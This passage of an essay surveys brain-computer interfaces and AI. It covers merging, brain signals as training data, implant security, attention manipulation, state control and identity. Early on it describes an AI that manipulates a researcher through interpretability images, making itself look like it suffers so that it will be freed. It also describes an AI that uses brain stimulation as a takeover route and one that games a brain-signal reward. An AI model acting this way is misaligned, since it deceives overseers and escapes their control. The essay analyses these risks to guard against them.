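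Brain stimulation today is so imprecise that doctors struggle to produce the effects they intend, and no experiment suggests that a device could make someone carry out a plan. But advocates of merging are counting on far more precise stimulation, and an AI that could use it to put a useful idea into someone's mind could also put in a harmful one. Designers could restrict the link to a few bits of data and one small region of the brain, but this would make it less useful as well as less risky.

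Removing stimulation altogether would block this route to takeover, but an AI with read-only access would learn about human psychology faster and could still influence the user through anything it displayed. niplav gives the example of a researcher using a tool that turns the inside of a neural network into pictures. A sufficiently capable AI might arrange its internal workings so that the pictures suggested it was suffering and should be set free. The same trick would work on a researcher without a BCI, so it is a reason to worry about persuasive AI in general, not only about implants.

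### Brain signals as training data

Using brain recordings to train AI avoids most of these dangers, because the device only has to read brain activity and people can take it off when they finish work. It also addresses a weakness in current training methods. Developers often ask someone which of two answers is better, but the reply conveys at most one bit of information, so it doesn't show whether the rejected answer was wrong, boring or rude.

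Long suggested that recording people's brain activity while they give feedback might give the AI a richer signal of approval than a yes or no. He also raised the possibility of training models to predict people's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that the models would process sentences more as people do, instead of learning to produce human-sounding answers by a method unlike human thought.

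A brain implant would record far more data than a person provides by choosing between answers. Someone comparing two answers every 30 seconds for half an hour provides at most 60 bits, while the speech implant in Card and colleagues' study produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or about 46 million in the same half hour. But most of those numbers would be noise or unrelated to the answers, so their value depends on how much they add to what the person could simply have said. If someone can explain in ten seconds that an answer was accurate but rude, the recording is useful only if it adds information to that explanation, not just to the single bit from the comparison.

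Interpreting the signals is the harder problem. Suppose a nurse asks an AI how to clean an infected wound, gets an excellent answer and feels disgusted reading it. A model trained to avoid the disgust signal would learn to give nurses vaguer answers. Developers could train a decoder to recognise disgust by showing people disgusting things, but they would still have to find out what disgusted each person and whether the disgust should count against the answer. They would normally ask, so the brain data would depend on the self-reports it was supposed to improve on.

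Reactions can also conflict with judgements, as when a flattering answer pleases someone who, on reflection, would rate it poorly. In that case the deliberate rating is the better guide to what the person wants, and adding the brain signal would make the AI worse. Some people hope to avoid this problem by finding where the brain stores values and reading them directly, but niplav cites work by Hayden and Niv suggesting that there may be no such place. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps its final aims separate from its habits and from the means of achieving those aims.

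An AI could also learn to produce the signal without producing what the signal stands for. Tuckute and colleagues searched for sentences that would strongly activate the brain's language areas. A powerful AI rewarded for triggering a brain signal for approval would have a strong incentive to search in a similar way for whatever triggered it in its users.

The speech and typing decoders of 2025 and 2026 show that developers can train models on neural data, but those models learn what a person is trying to say, not what the person would approve of in a new situation. Conduit's decoder comes closer, because it is meant to infer what its wearer wants an AI to do. A fair test for alignment would train one model on ordinary ratings and another on the same ratings plus brain recordings, spend the same amount on each, and compare how well they followed people's considered wishes in situations outside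 the training data. It would also include facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate, which a camera and a wristband can measure far more cheaply. If brain data worked best, developers could use recordings from paid volunteers, and nobody else would need a BCI.

Shulman suggests a use for reading the brain that Long's categories leave out. If the leaders of the United States and China could each verify that the other side was telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI, they might be able to agree on one. This would require a lie detector that worked on people with strong reasons to defeat it, but the decoding experiments so far have all used cooperative volunteers.

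### Making people smarter without an AI in the loop

Some sceptics of merging are much more favourable to human enhancement. Shulman thinks that improving human intelligence could help with alignment if enough people benefited before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work. He doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months after it arrives, because the AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same. Any human–AI combination would soon consist almost entirely of AI. Enhancement would therefore have to help people make better decisions while they still controlled the outcome.

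This goal is better defined than merging, and it doesn't require connecting anyone to a system they can't trust. In principle, a device that improved memory could run a fixed program that doctors had tested. But BCIs may be a poor way to achieve it. Shulman notes that much of the difference in ability between people comes from early brain development, which an implant in an adult can't redo. Genetic changes could act early enough, but they would take decades to have an effect.

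Smarter people might also build dangerous AI faster. niplav argues that unless BCIs increase wisdom as well as intelligence, they would speed up work on AI's abilities as much as work on its safety, for no net gain. One reply is that a BCI company that cared about alignment could give its devices only to safety researchers. This looks even less likely than when niplav wrote, because Musk and OpenAI now have stakes in both BCIs and advanced AI, and neither has a reason to keep the devices from their own engineers. Another reply is that people may be building risky AI only because they haven't properly considered the arguments against it, and more intelligence would help them consider those arguments. There is little evidence for this, since the people building AI are already very intelligent and many know the arguments well.

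niplav still came away slightly more favourable to BCIs than before, and guessed that research on them was worth about 1.5 times as much for alignment as he or she had previously thought. niplav also continued to think that the same effort would probably do more good elsewhere, for instance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

### If the AI is already aligned

Most of the arguments on both sides assume that alignment has failed. If it succeeds, the AI won't want to dominate anyone, so it will have no reason to remove the human, and the conflict between species that Altman describes won't arise. The danger of letting it stimulate a brain would be mainly medical, apart from attacks by other people. Merging would be much safer, but there would also be much less for it to protect people from.

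Solving alignment would not remove Musk's fear of a dictator, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with a person who wants to rule everyone else. Giving BCIs to the public would not help much against someone with a far more powerful AI. Alignment would make Musk's complaint about slow communication much weaker, since, as Shulman points out, an AI trying to help would understand very well what people meant when they spoke to it.

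Solving alignment would not reduce Buterin's worry about people becoming pets. Wiblin told him that he didn't find the prospect so terrible. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe and let him play, and he could imagine enjoying something similar again. Buterin answered that many people plainly want more than comfort, and pointed to those who make tens of millions of dollars and don't retire. They disagree about what makes a life good. A BCI would not necessarily give Buterin what he wants either, because a person who insisted on making every decision would slow down even a friendly AI, and an aligned AI might let them do so only because they had asked.

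## How a neural link could be turned against its user

Even if the AI were perfectly aligned, other people could use the link against its user. An intruder could break into the device, the company that sells it could use it to hold the user's attention, and a government could use it to find or suppress dissent. Some of these abuses need a device that reads the brain, some need one that stimulates it, and some depend mainly on a network connection, so a limit that prevents one may not prevent the others.

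### Breaking into an implant

*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) models the threats to a typical patient with a wireless implant. The Yale team sorts attacks by how close the attacker has to get. Some require touching the hardware, some go through a paired device such as the patient's phone, some need access to the same local network, and some work over the internet. The researchers worry mainly about the last three, because few attackers can touch hardware inside a skull.

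The first weak point is the software update. An implant has to run for 12 to 15 years where no technician can reach it, so its maker needs a way to change the software from outside. An attacker who installed a fake update could disable the implant or take control of it, and a patient may need surgery to restore a disabled implant.

Many older medical devices lack authentication and accept commands from anyone who manages to connect. Wireless links let more people try to connect. In newer designs with several implants in one brain, a forged signal from one implant could trigger stimulation by another.

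Neural devices often don't encrypt their data at all. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which none of seven existing devices, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink, used encryption. Encryption uses power, and the comparison treats 15 milliwatts as the safe limit for an implant. A research design called HALO encrypted data within that limit, so the power limit doesn't rule out encryption.

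An intruder could do the most direct harm through an implant that stimulates the brain, by causing unwanted movements or changing the treatment. Tampering with an implant that only reads brain signals could also do harm. An intruder could make a speech decoder add or remove words, and listeners would hear the altered speech in the patient's own synthetic voice.

The researchers recommend updates that need no surgery, with checks at every stage and a way to restore the last working version. People who only need to view data should have a login that can't change settings, and patients should be able to block any login. The researchers also want data encrypted on its way in and out of the brain, and network connections kept to a minimum. An implant needs to connect only while it transfers data or receives new settings, so patients should be able to switch the connection off the rest of the time.

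That last recommendation suits an epilepsy implant, which can detect and treat seizures by itself. It suits an AI assistant much less well, because most powerful AI models run in data centres and the user would want the link open all day. Decoding the signals on the device and sending out only finished requests would partly solve this, but some companies want to do the opposite and feed brain signals straight into AI models.

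There appears to be no public record of an attack on a patient with an implanted BCI. Schroder and colleagues cite only research demonstrations, including a 2011 remote attack on an insulin pump. The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that implants are secure, since so few people have one that criminals have had little to gain from an attack.

### Private information from a gaming headset

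An attacker may be able to get a user's brain data through an app the user installs. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, using an EEG headset sold for gaming. The makers of such headsets ran app stores, and any app could receive the full brain signal while controlling what appeared on the screen.

The experiment relied on a well-known brain response. The voltage on the scalp tends to peak about 300 milliseconds after someone sees a picture that means something to them, such as a familiar face. Twenty-eight computer science students wore the headset while digits, cash machines, bank cards, months, faces and maps flashed up for a quarter of a second each. The researchers used the size of the responses to guess details such as a digit of a PIN and the student's bank and birth month.

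On average, the recordings reduced the uncertainty about the answer by roughly 15 to 40 per cent compared with random guessing. For a digit from 0 to 9, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A reduction of that size would leave 2.0 to 2.8 bits, which is like guessing among four to seven digits instead of ten. That would help a thief, but most guesses would still be wrong.

The conditions also favoured the attack. The students sat still and followed instructions, and their PINs were random numbers they had memorised for the experiment. An early attempt to identify the students' banks from logos failed because the students recognised all of them. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* that an attacker can often recover part of a PIN this way, but found that recovering all of it remained difficult.

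Better sensors would presumably leak more, because a cleaner signal helps both the apps users want and the apps that spy on them. The simplest protection is to give apps only the decoded command they need. Encryption would not have helped the students, because their headsets were sending the data to an app that had permission to receive it.

### When a safety certificate passes and the decoder fails

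Schroder and colleagues also want regulators to require proof that manufacturers have trained their decoders to withstand inputs designed to fool them. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, shows how a mathematical proof of robustness can mislead. One common type of certificate guarantees that

change in output ≤ *L* × *ε*

where *ε* is the size of a disturbance to the signal and *L* is the most that the decoder can amplify it. Bindra tested a decoder that used EEG to work out which of four movements a person was imagining. The guarantee held for all nine people in the data. Yet disturbances of size 0.25, chosen to mislead the decoder, cut its average accuracy from 59 to 34 per cent, when guessing would give 25.

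Both results are correct, because the certificate limits how far the decoder's scores can move but not which answer scores highest. If "left hand" scores 5.0 and "right hand" scores 4.8, a guarantee that neither score will move by more than 3 doesn't protect the user. Bindra also ran a stricter check, which passes an answer only if its lead is too large for the disturbance to overturn. No answer passed at any level of disturbance, so a regulator who had asked for the stricter check would have seen the problem.

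The recordings came from EEG rather than implants, and the simulated attacker could calculate exactly which disturbance would do the most damage. But strong random noise, with no attacker, cut accuracy by 31 percentage points, which would be just as dangerous for someone steering a wheelchair.

Bindra also found that a network trained to recognise emotions kept enough information to identify which of 15 people a recording came from. A simple classifier using the network's internal numbers was right 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing, even though the test recordings came from a later session. A company that deleted the raw recordings and names but kept those numbers could still often tell its users apart.

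### A product that learns what holds attention

The company that makes a neural link could use it against the user without having to hack it. Social media apps already use what people click and how long they watch to make them come back more often and stay longer. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, warn that consumer devices could use brain data for the same purpose.

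A video app controlled by a headband could choose each clip based on the brain's response to the last one, just as an AI could choose each sentence. Over thousands of clips, it would learn what holds that wearer's attention. The wearer would never have to press anything, and they can't stop themselves from reacting to a clip that makes them angry as easily as they can avoid clicking on it.

The software can harm users without anyone at the company intending it. If it is designed to maximise viewing time, it will favour whatever keeps people watching, including things that make them anxious. A brain signal that predicts more viewing doesn't show whether the viewer will be glad to have watched, and Bublitz and colleagues note that people often regret how much they use digital products.

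Companies have long been interested in such signals. Martinovic and colleagues describe how the market research company Nielsen acquired NeuroFocus, which later developed an EEG headset and advertised it in 2011 as a way to capture consumers' "deep subconscious responses". But no experiment described here shows that a recommendation system using brain data holds people's attention better than one using clicks, and a noisy headband might add very little to what a phone already records.

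This kind of manipulation only requires a device that reads brain activity. Keeping the data off the internet would protect the user's privacy but wouldn't stop the loop, because the software that chooses the clips could run on the headband or the phone. A device that also stimulates the brain would let the company change the viewer's response instead of the clip. For example, a device sold to improve concentration could make the company's own app feel slightly more rewarding. Nobody can do this reliably today, but it would be hard for a user to detect because it would feel like enjoying the app.

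Bublitz and colleagues admit that the evidence on many harms from digital technology is "still inconclusive". They argue that regulators should act on the risk anyway, because people can't make an informed choice about a device when nobody knows what it does to them. They propose a Mental Impact Assessment, which would test a device for effects on thought, mood and behaviour under realistic conditions before it went on sale. Under their proposal, companies could not sell non-medical implants until such a test exists and regulators have dealt with the other ethical problems. The proposal would also ban non-medical implants for children.

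Putting the burden of proof on the seller of a brain implant that nobody medically needs is reasonable, but the assessment may be harder to carry out than the proposal suggests. Bublitz and colleagues point out that researchers still don't properly understand how smartphone apps affect thinking, even after years of use by huge numbers of people. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would be even less likely to find subtle effects, or effects that appear only when users' friends have the product too. The proposal therefore includes monitoring after a device goes on sale, but some of the harm may have happened by then.

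The moratorium also covers only implants. Bublitz and colleagues defend this as a practical boundary because implants tend to be more powerful than wearable devices. A headband that tuned a video feed to its wearer's brain would remain legal.

### What governments have already tried

Governments have tried to control minds with much cruder tools than a neural link. Meier (2025), in *Mind Control*, examines MKUltra, an illegal programme that the CIA ran from 1953 to 1973. The agency experimented on thousands of people, some without their knowledge or consent, to find a truth serum and ways to manipulate behaviour.

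Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, approved the programme after allegations that communist governments had brainwashed American prisoners of war, according to Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat* (2025). Experimenters played recordings on a loop to people in drug-induced sleep, hoping to change their personalities. They gave others strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some of these people lost important memories, and some could no longer walk or eat without help. Meier says the CIA "just didn't get very far", at least as far as anyone knows.

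Meier concludes that BCIs could achieve some of MKUltra's original aims and that interest in mind control persists. The evidence that devices can read brain activity is stronger than the evidence that they can control it. In 2019, parents in China were alarmed that schoolchildren were wearing headsets that tracked their brainwaves to improve their concentration. Such headsets can't reveal what a child is thinking, but their use shows that mass monitoring could begin with a cheap device and a harmless-sounding purpose.

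The evidence that a neural link could control its user comes from unintended effects of brain stimulation. Meier describes a patient, reported in 2006, who was receiving deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The patient, who had no criminal record, broke into a parked car when the stimulator was on and returned to normal when it was off. Stimulation can clearly change behaviour a great deal, but Meier told the Harvard Gazette that nobody could produce such an effect at will or predict which stimulation would cause it.

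### Searching a population for dissent

A government would struggle to find a few dissidents in a large population, even with a very good detector. Suppose it screens a million people for 100 who are plotting against it, using a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for plotters and non-plotters alike.

- Plotters found: 99 per cent of 100, or 99 people.
- Innocent people flagged: 1 per cent of 999,900, or about 10,000 people.

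Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be plotters. If the errors were random, testing them again would leave about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people flagged. A second test would help much less if the same people kept failing for the same reason, such as fear of the police.

Researchers have also come nowhere near 99 per cent accuracy in detecting hidden opinions. Kunz and colleagues' classifier fell well short of that figure on just seven words of inner speech, even with a willing participant who had electrodes in the brain.

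A democratic government that arrested 10,000 innocent people would probably face lawsuits and lose the next election, but a dictatorship might find the arrests acceptable. It could use the test to narrow a million suspects to about 10,000 and have informers watch them, or it could punish all 10,000 and frighten everyone else. An inaccurate test might still work, because people who believe the state can read their thoughts may try not to have dangerous ones. MKUltra's experimenters went on hurting people for years with methods that didn't work, so poor accuracy alone is unlikely to stop a determined agency.

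### Rafferty's argument about lasting dictatorship

In *A new x-risk factor* (2020), Jack Rafferty, a co-founder of the charity LEEP, argues that BCIs could make a dictatorship permanent. Rafferty treats this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Rafferty (2021), a journal version of the argument, begins with surveillance. Dictators fall partly because people around them hide their disloyalty until they see a chance to act. A device that read attitudes could reveal what a careful official keeps to himself, which ordinary surveillance can't do. Stimulation would go further. A government that could make people feel loyal, or unable to feel anger towards the state, could treat the whole population and would no longer need to pick out the 100 plotters from the million.

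The next step concerns countries over time. Today democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorship, and dictatorships sometimes become free. If BCIs prevented revolt and nuclear weapons deterred invasion, Rafferty argues, countries could still fall but could never recover. A simple model makes the point. If *f* is the yearly chance that a free country falls and *r* is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes free, then in the long run

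share of countries that are free = *r* / (*r* + *f*)

With *f* at 0.5 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, two-thirds of countries are free at any time. If *r* drops to zero, the share eventually falls to zero, however small *f* is, but it falls slowly. At the same rate of collapse, 61 per cent of today's free countries would still be free after a century and 8 per cent after five centuries.

The 2020 version estimates the risk over the next 100 years by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

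| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or states develop the necessary BCIs and many people use them | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads to all the major powers | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches essentially everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

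Rafferty rounds the cautious result to 1 per cent and compares it with two other estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting world dictatorship at 5 per cent over 1,000 years, or about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. Rafferty is only moderately confident that his figures are right to within a factor of ten. He accepts that if they were a hundred times too high, there would be a reasonable case for working on other risks instead.

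The 70 per cent in the first row is the easiest to dispute. Rafferty reasoned that these BCIs would be easier to build than artificial general intelligence, which researchers in a 2011 survey had given a 50 per cent chance by 2100. But AI has since advanced far faster than brain stimulation, perhaps because software developers can run an experiment in minutes, while experiments on living brains take months and can injure people. He also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of BCI researchers expected products for healthy users within ten years, but a gaming headset would count as such a product. Changing only the 70 per cent to 10 per cent reduces the total to 0.12 per cent.

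### How many people would need a device

Rafferty's argument depends on cheap, accurate, two-way devices being used by a large part of the population. No existing device is both cheap and accurate, since the accurate ones require brain surgery. In the 2020 estimate, a government counts as controlling its people once it controls about 20 per cent of them, which is 10 million people in a country of 50 million. If they all needed implants and surgeons could operate on 1,000 a day, the operations would take about 27 years. A wearable device that could both read and alter emotions would avoid the need for surgery, but nobody knows how to build one.

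A dictator might need to implant far fewer people. Those best placed to overthrow him are generals, police chiefs and senior officials, and at 1,000 operations a day, surgeons could implant 50,000 of them in under two months. But they are also the people best able to refuse, and they would have a strong reason to remove him before their turn came. He would also have to trust the engineers who controlled the devices, because anyone able to change the generals' loyalties could take his place.

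People might also adapt. The brain changes in response to stimulation, so someone punished for one pattern of activity could learn to think about resistance using a different one. Software could learn to recognise the new pattern, but it might not always succeed. Mass monitoring would be much easier if a decoder trained on a few people worked on everyone else. Decoders now need less training data from each user than they used to, which is a warning sign, though the evidence comes from experiments on typing and speech rather than political attitudes.

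Free countries could use the same technology to protect themselves. Soldiers might agree to a brain scan that confirmed they meant to obey the constitution, which would lower *f* in the model as well as *r*. The scan would need the same reliable mind-reading, which doesn't yet exist, and if a government could demand it of soldiers, a later government could extend it to civilians. Rafferty's argument also has a more general weakness, because his process takes centuries and other technologies will change the balance first. A government with loyal AI to watch its citizens and run its police might have little need to put anything in their heads.

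The 1 per cent figure is therefore better read as a way of laying out the argument than as a measurement. The argument still identifies a danger the other abuses don't pose, because a government that could suppress the wish to resist would also suppress the usual means of correcting the mistake.

The security measures that protect a patient from criminals would do little against a state. Encryption and logins keep out people without permission, but a government can order the manufacturer to give it permission, or make the devices itself. A switch that turns off the wireless connection helps only people who are allowed to use it. Rafferty sees weak security as a possible defence, since outsiders could hack the devices to free their users, or disable them with an electromagnetic pulse. Both would be dangerous for anyone who relied on an implant medically, and hacking would be much harder if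 the manufacturer followed Schroder and colleagues' advice.

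## What coupling does to agency, dependence and identity

A neural link can change a person even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. It can affect how far they act on their own decisions, how well they cope without the device, and whether they still feel like the same person. Some evidence comes from patients who have lived with brain implants over the past few decades, but most of their devices are far simpler than the links that Merge Labs or Conduit want to build.

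### The NeuroVista trial

In November 2010, a surgeon in Melbourne laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of Rita Leggett's brain. She was 49 and had lived with epilepsy since birth. A Seattle company, NeuroVista, had developed the implant to predict seizures, and Leggett was one of the first 15 people to try it. The electrodes sent recordings to a unit in her chest, which relayed them to a handheld box. After recording about half a dozen of her typical seizures, the researchers tuned an algorithm to her brain. From then on, a red light on the box meant a seizure was likely in about fifteen minutes.

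That gave her time to get somewhere safe and take medication. According to Christine Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), the predictions worked remarkably well for three of the ten patients who completed the trial. Leggett was one of them, and she stopped having seizures. "We became one," she told Kenneally. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and Leggett's doctors had to remove the device because nobody would be left to deal with a dead battery, a broken lead or an infection. When Kenneally visited her in 2020, Leggett wept and said she missed it.

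Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, tracked down six of the patients. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports that four felt more confident and more in control with the device. A fifth ignored its warnings, and the sixth felt she had lost control. Only one, whose words match Leggett's, said the device "became me". Another was glad of the extra confidence but said, "I don't think it changed me as a person".

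Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, hated her device. She had wanted to be a dancer and had never accepted her diagnosis. The light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when the device was removed. One of Gilbert's interviewees, who may be the same woman, had coped by pretending that her epilepsy didn't exist, and the warnings made that impossible. In both accounts, accurate information from the device caused the harm. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers may turn away volunteers who already struggle with their self-image as patients. They say this wouldn't deny anyone treatment, because an early trial isn't treatment.

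NeuroVista's device only recorded brain activity and signalled to its user with a light and a beep, so a limit on stimulation would not have changed Leggett's attachment or Galvin's misery.

It is less clear how much of Leggett's new self came from being joined to a machine. She had been having a seizure every week or so since she was 18. A drug that stopped them might also have made her feel like a new person, and she might have grieved losing it. It would help to know whether she would still miss the device if another treatment controlled her seizures equally well. Gilbert first spoke to her two years after she lost the device, and grief may have coloured her memory of having it.

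In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) followed the experience of one patient, Leggett, over six years. They conclude that she gained new abilities to act and suffered lasting trauma when she lost them, and they suggest that removing her implant may have infringed her rights. They go further in a passage that appears in MIT Technology Review's *A brain implant changed her life*, writing that the company had created a new person and that removing the device "terminated" that person. Leggett's own account is good evidence of the trauma but poor evidence that anybody ceased to exist, because the woman who wept in 2020 remembered having the device and mourned it as her own loss.

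### Implants without a company

Unlike Leggett, people with the Argus II retinal implant kept their devices, but they lost the manufacturer's support. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II to people blinded by retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses captured images, and 60 electrodes on the retina turned them into rough patterns of light. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that more than 350 people had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. One of them, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan but couldn't get the company to tell his doctors whether an MRI would be safe with his implant.

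Losing the device hurt these users whether or not they felt it was part of them, because they had arranged their lives around it and some had to carry useless hardware in their heads.

An AI link would add a second supplier that could fail. A brain implant has to last for more than a decade, but AI companies replace their models within months. If a user had spent a year learning to think with one model, its replacement could feel like a milder version of the removal of Leggett's implant, though it would involve no surgery.

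### Does brain stimulation change people?

At least 200,000 people worldwide have a neural implant, and many of them receive deep brain stimulation (DBS). Their experiences are the best evidence of what happens when a device changes brain activity for years.

The argument began with a French team's 2006 study of only 29 people with Parkinson's disease. According to Kenneally, 65 per cent of patients had a breakdown in their marriage or relationship within two years of an otherwise successful operation, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. Each percentage represents at most 19 people. One patient felt like an electronic doll. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness, and that it no longer worked when the symptoms went away.

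Gilbert has also done more than most to cast doubt on such findings. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review by Gilbert and his co-authors, which found that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity or agency. All eight studies that investigated such changes lacked a control group. Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem relatively rare, and that ethicists have written so much about them because they are philosophically interesting.

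Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) came to a similar view in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* They found little evidence that stable traits such as extraversion change after the operation, though patients fairly consistently felt they were making progress towards their own goals at work, at home and in their free time. But most samples were too small to reveal modest effects, and there had been only one randomised trial. Parkinson's disease and its drugs also affect personality. The drugs can cause gambling and hypersexuality, and when doctors lower the dose because the stimulation is working, some patients become apathetic.

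Switching a stimulator on and off often can't show whether the current itself changes a patient's personality. Pugh and colleagues work through the possible results. If the personality changes while the device is on, although the symptoms don't improve, and changes back when it is off, the current is probably responsible. If the symptoms improve and the personality stays the same, getting better doesn't by itself change who someone is. In many real cases, however, symptoms and personality change together and revert together, so either the current or the recovery could have changed the personality. To separate the two, researchers would need a group of patients who had recovered just as much by other means. Few such patients exist, because DBS is usually a last resort.

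Pugh and colleagues think that the cause matters less than whether the change is bad for the patient. That seems right in medicine, but it would be less satisfactory for an enhancement implant, because a healthy buyer has no illness to recover from. If the buyer became reckless or withdrawn, people would suspect the device first, and a regulator would need to know which setting to forbid.

Psychiatric treatment is often meant to change the person. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can behave more as they want to once stimulation suppresses their pathological thoughts. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD for *Becoming more oneself?*, whose title reflects the same idea. But in Gilbert's interviews with 17 DBS patients, those who had felt more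 alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves after it.

People who use a BCI to move things often describe a gain in agency too. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) draws on interviews with nine BCI users. One said that by about the second day of training, she had stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and started saying "I moved my arm". But using a BCI can also restrict what people feel. Another interviewee found that emotions disrupted the signal and described having to be "dead inside" to keep control.

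### Who wrote the sentence

The users in those interviews tended to blame themselves when the device made a mistake. One got cross with herself for not concentrating, although the decoder could just as well have been at fault. This is a reason to be careful in deciding who is responsible for what a BCI user says, now that a language model may supply much of the wording.

A model that drafts whole replies contributes much more to what a person says than one that helps a speech decoder choose between words. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, uses the implant to move a cursor. Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review in May 2025 that Smith had begun using a program that listens to the conversation and has the chatbot Grok suggest answers, which a synthetic copy of his old voice can speak. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend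 who loves horses, Smith chose Grok's joking suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

In a simpler exchange, a friend invites a BCI user to dinner on Saturday, and the user wants to reply with something like "Can't, too tired". The model offers three drafts. One declines because he is exhausted, one reads "I'd love to, but can we make it another weekend?", and the third accepts. He picks the second.

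The message is a refusal, as he intended, but the model added the warmth and the proposal of another weekend. Choosing one of three options conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while a sentence of 48 characters carries about 48 bits at the usual rate of 1 bit per character. By that measure he supplied about 3 per cent of the sentence. His responsibility for it is greater than that, as a minister's is for a letter that an assistant drafted, because he read the sentence, could have rejected it, and let his friend take it as his.

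That approval means more if he could easily have written something else. At 6 words a minute, the speed that Card and colleagues' participant managed with a head-controlled mouse, writing those ten words himself would take 100 seconds. At 56 words a minute, it would take 11 seconds. The slower user may accept a draft that is only roughly right because the conversation will have moved on before he can write his own. A faster decoder would therefore give him more authorship as well as more speed, because he would have time to reject the model's draft and write his own.

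Suppose the friend later complains that he promised another weekend and never suggested one. The promise is his if he read the draft and chose it, but not if he was aiming at the first draft and the decoder registered the second. In that case the fault lies with the equipment or its maker. The hardest case is a draft that contains an invented fact, such as a hospital appointment on Saturday. He should have noticed it, but the company should not have given him a model that makes up excuses, and it would be unfair to put all the blame on him for one click.

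A record of the final text couldn't distinguish these cases. A useful record would contain all three drafts, how long he had to read them, the decoder's confidence in the selection, and any attempt to undo it. Even that would not show what he would have written alone. It would also preserve drafts he rejected, and in a custody dispute a lawyer might read out a bitter one as evidence of what he was thinking. The user should therefore control the record, and a court should treat unused drafts as the model's guesses.

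*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes how an intention can get lost when the brain signal carries less information than a choice among drafts would. The BCI reduces a complicated state of mind to something like "yes" or "negative feeling". A language model then guesses what the person means from the context and from patterns in its training data, and produces fluent text. A signal of frustration could come out as a request for help, a wish to do something else or a complaint of pain. Training the model on the user's old letters and messages would make the text sound more like them, but it would make a wrong guess harder for their family to spot.

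Their argument is conceptual and doesn't draw on a study of users. It applies much more to devices that detect moods or simple answers than to a speech implant that picks up nearly every word. It also suggests testing any such system by measuring how often users reject its output when rejecting it is easy.

A user who reads drafts on a screen can see that they came from somewhere else. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* imagines a fighter pilot whose implant receives data directly from the AI of an accompanying drone. If the pilot felt at one with that AI, the idea of overriding it might stop making sense to them, and they would no longer be a real check on the weapon. Nobody has built such a link. The same problem arises in Bashkansky's 2035 scenario, where answers arrive as flashes of intuition, because a person can't easily decline a suggestion they experience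 as their own idea.

### Could the AI be part of the user's mind?

One response is that the AI has become part of the user's mind, so its contribution doesn't compete with the user's. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to go to a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto's belief about the address is partly in the notebook. They require that the notebook be constantly available and easy to use, and that Otto trust it automatically. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information in the past.

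As Zhao and Lin report, Cassinadri and Ienca applied this reasoning to the patient who lost her seizure predictor. They count the device as part of her cognitive system because it was always with her and she trusted and depended on it. If they are right, removing it was closer to damaging her mind than to repossessing her property.

A chatbot fits the argument less well, because Otto wrote his notebook entries himself, while the three dinner replies contained thoughts the user had never had. A language model may pass the tests of availability and ease of use. Automatic trust would also help it qualify as part of the mind, but trusting it that way is unwise because it invents facts.

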